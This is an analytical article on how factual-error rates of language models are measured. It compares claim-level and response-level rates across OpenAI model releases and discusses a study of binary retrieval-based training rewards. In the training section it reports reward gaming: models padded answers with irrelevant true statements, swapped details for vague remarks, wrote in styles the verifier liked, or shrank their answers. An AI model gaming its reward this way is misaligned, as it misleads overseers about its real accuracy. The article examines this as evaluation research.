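Without the severity filter, the share of responses counted as having an error would be much higher. If all errors were independent, about 66% of GPT-4o's responses and 48% of gpt-5-main's would contain at least one. Real errors cluster, so the true figures are probably lower. A company that withheld every gpt-5-main response with any factual error might still lose a large share of them, while withholding only those with a major error would remove 12%. How the company defines a major error can therefore matter more than which of the two models it uses.

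The grader's own mistakes add uncertainty. When people checked the claims it had extracted, they agreed with its verdict 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify errors that people had missed. The 25% disagreement rate is still larger than any claim error rate in the table. The same grader judged all four models, so the differences between them are probably more reliable than the absolute rates.

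In later comparisons, the share of responses with errors has fallen proportionally less than the share of incorrect claims. In OpenAI's tests, as reported by the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses had a major error, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it compared the model with GPT-5.2 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. For GPT-5.5, the Substack writer karozieminski quotes two figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

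| New model and old model | Improvement per claim | Improvement per response | Errors that count in a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main and GPT-4o | 26% | 44% | Major |
| gpt-5-thinking and o3 | 65% | 78% | Major |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking | 47% | 34% | Major |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 | 33% | 18% | Any |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | about 23% | 3% | Any |

If any error counts against a response and responses stay the same length, the share of responses with an error should fall by a smaller proportion than the share of wrong claims. Suppose an old model gets 15% of its claims wrong and a new one gets 10% wrong, both in ten-claim responses with independent errors. The share of wrong claims falls by a third, but the share of responses with an error falls by only 19%, from 80% to 65%, because many responses that used to contain two or three errors still contain one. These invented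 numbers are close to the figures for GPT-5.4.

Longer responses can remove most of the remaining improvement in the share of responses with an error. According to karozieminski, GPT-5.5 puts more names, dates and other specifics into each answer, so the chance of at least one mistake barely changes. The post describes single claims as right about 23% more often, which could mean more correct claims or fewer false ones. If it means 23% fewer false ones, the old model in the last example could go from 15% false claims to 11.6%. But if responses also grew from ten claims to twelve, the share with an error would fall by only 4%.

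Whether GPT-5.5 is then a better model depends on the reader. The longer answers help someone who wants as many correct facts as possible, but someone who has to put the whole answer into a legal filing has almost the same chance as before of including an error.

Rates from different tests are not comparable either. In the first table, gpt-5-thinking has a response rate of 4.8% and a claim rate of 4.5%, while Aigazine's figures for GPT-5 Thinking are 7.3% and 1.1%. OpenAI presumably changed the prompts or the grading between the tests.

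OpenAI has since changed what it measures. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses only prompts where users had flagged an error, and measures how often a whole response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors slightly less often than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures, and Astra did clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both.

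OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) has the closest equivalent to the 2025 data. It covers the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one, this time without a severity filter. OpenAI ran the tests on three sets of difficult prompts, one of them covering medical, legal and financial questions. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% lower error rates than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets. OpenAI's summary gives one figure per set, not separate figures for claims and responses.

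Counting how often a model repeats a flagged error avoids the problem of length, because each response can fail in only one specified way, however long it is. It also focuses on errors that users cared enough to report. But OpenAI chose the prompts because earlier models had failed on them. A new model can score well by making a different mistake on the same prompt, so this measure should be reported with the rate of errors of any kind.

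HalluHard scores some responses claim by claim and others as a whole. It has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and coding, and a language model writes follow-up questions to turn each into a conversation. In law, research and medicine, Fan and colleagues measure the share of checkable claims whose reference is wrong or doesn't support them. In coding, they judge each response as a whole because citations are usually unavailable for code, so the judge has no cited source to compare single claims with. The judge looks for nonexistent packages and imports, and for calls to nonexistent functions or options.

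A strict standard also makes sense for code because one call to a missing function can stop a whole program. But it makes the benchmark's overall average harder to interpret, since that average combines shares of claims with shares of responses. If every coding response contained twenty function calls and one of them was invented, the rate for coding would be 100%, even though only 5% of the calls were invented. The best configuration in the tests, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average rate of about 30%. This is neither the chance that a claim is false nor the chance that a response contains an error, so the separate rates for each domain are more informative.

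OpenAI already corrects for length in another test, HealthBench, which uses medical conversations. Long answers have an advantage there because they can meet more of the criteria that earn points. OpenAI ran several models at different levels of verbosity to estimate how much length raises the score. On the professional version of the test, it now deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. A similar correction could give the share of responses with an error at a standard length, which would make it much easier to compare models whose answers differ in length.

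A report of an error rate should also include the share of correct answers, because a model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of the questions and o4-mini to 75%, but their shares of correct answers were almost equal, at 22% and 24%. gpt-5-thinking-mini made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half of the questions, which is a real improvement.

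### Rewarding a model during training

The best evidence for a strict rule comes from training. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained models to make fewer false statements about the world using a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). For each training prompt, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. After the model writes a response, the program finds the eight most relevant passages, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole response against them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

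The reward ignores claims that the pages neither support nor contradict. It also gives full credit to "I don't know", since that contradicts nothing. The verifier doesn't split the response into claims, which makes the process two to four times as fast as scoring claims one by one.

The training method compares several responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

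Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses pass, each passing response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6, whether it contains one contradiction or nine. If all eight fail, all have an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that prompt.

A second term in the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model:

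objective = expected reward − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model's probabilities for its responses have moved (KL divergence), and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Chen and colleagues compared Binary RAR with VeriScore, a graded reward equal to the share of a response's claims that the evidence supports. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with each hallucination rate averaged over two tests. AlpacaEval measures how often a language-model judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, corrected for length.

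| Model | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore (graded) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The Binary RAR and VeriScore rewards reduced false claims in long answers by similar amounts. Most of the difference comes from biographies, where the rates were 45.8% for Binary RAR and 51.7% for VeriScore, compared with 29.2% and 29.5% on the other set of long answers. Binary RAR had a clearer advantage in answer quality, which stayed about the same as before, while VeriScore's fell well behind on AlpacaEval.

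According to Chen and colleagues, the model learned to exploit VeriScore. It could raise the share of supported claims by adding true but irrelevant statements, or by replacing informative details with general remarks that are hard to get wrong. Adding irrelevant statements doesn't help under Binary RAR, because true statements can't make up for a contradiction.

The smaller Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern. False claims in long answers fell from 66.2% to 37.7% with Binary RAR and to 46.9% with VeriScore. The AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with Binary RAR and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore.

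These comparisons change several things at once, because VeriScore splits the response into claims and counts unsupported ones as failures. Chen and colleagues therefore tested three other rewards. The closest to a direct test of strictness kept the same verifier but had it rate factuality from 0 to 10 instead of giving a pass or fail. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier scored higher, and the balance between accuracy and quality was worse than with Binary RAR. A general quality rating from 0 to 10, with no special attention to facts, did worse still, raising the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers to 65.4%.

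The other two variants still split the response into claims, as VeriScore does. One gave a reward of 1 if at least half of the claims were supported, and the quality of the answers still fell. So a yes-or-no reward isn't enough by itself, though this one was far more lenient than an "any error" rule. The other rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, and the model produced statements that were less relevant. Chen and colleagues conclude that Binary RAR works because it judges the response as a whole and gives a binary verdict. They didn't test the closest match to a contradiction cutoff, a reward that splits the response into claims and fails it if any claim is contradicted.

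Binary RAR has its own weakness, because a model can lower its hallucination rate by giving very short answers, which rarely contradict anything. This happened when β was only 0.001, and the model's AlpacaEval score fell as well. Raising β to 0.003 prevented the problem. Chen and colleagues did not see it in their main Qwen3-8B run, which used 0.001, so it probably occurred with Qwen3-4B, for which they settled on 0.003. The right value of β seems to depend on the model.

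The way training ended may also have favoured Binary RAR. The stated rule was to stop a run if any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%. VeriScore's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, which the rule should have prevented, so the two runs may not have ended on equal terms. The results also cover only two sizes of one model family. Two methods from 2026 described earlier, *CARE* and *V-Rubrics*, keep graded credit and add a veto for serious faults, so designers haven't settled on a pure pass-or-fail reward.

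### Why a good reward can be a poor audit score

A strict reward, which is 1 if a response has no errors and 0 otherwise, loses little by ignoring the number of errors, because training applies it to many responses and the share that earn a 1 rises as the model improves. Suppose a model writes ten claims per response and its errors are independent. If 30% of its claims are false, about 3% of its responses are free of errors. At 20% the figure is 11%, and at 10% it is 35%. An auditor usually has only one verdict on one response, and can't tell from it how many errors a flagged response contains.

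Repetition also makes the verifier's random mistakes less harmful in training. If it wrongly fails a few good responses, thousands of other comparisons still push the model in the right direction. In an audit, the same mistake withholds someone's answer or uses up a reviewer's time. Systematic mistakes are a greater danger in training, because the model can learn to exploit them, as it did with the 0-to-10 rating. The main advantage Chen and colleagues found for a binary reward is that it is harder to exploit. That matters much less when the responses come from a model that never trained on the score.

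Scoring responses for a reward is also easier than scoring them for an audit, since a reward only has to separate responses to the same prompt. Subtracting their average score removes the effect of a difficult question or a topic that needs a long answer. An audit ranks responses to different prompts against each other, so a strict score will give lower scores to long answers on difficult topics even when the model handled those topics well.

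Chen and colleagues evaluated their own results on long answers with a graded score, the share of claims that the evidence failed to support, rather than a strict flag. Qwen3-8B made an average of 30.0 claims per biography before training and 13.6 afterwards, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 per biography to 5. Unless the remaining errors were concentrated in a small share of the biographies, a strict flag would have failed most biographies both before and after training, and the fourfold reduction in errors would have looked like a minor gain.

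The claim counts also show that the model became more selective rather than just answering less. In a test of short factual questions, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55% of the time after training. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. A strict flag could not have shown this selectivity, because the version that collapsed into very short answers would also have looked good under it.

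If a company selects or trains its models on the score it later uses for audits, exploitation of that score becomes a problem in audits too. Using a different verifier for the audit reduces that risk. For long answers, Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to determine the rewards and GPT-4.1 mini to check the claims in the final evaluation.
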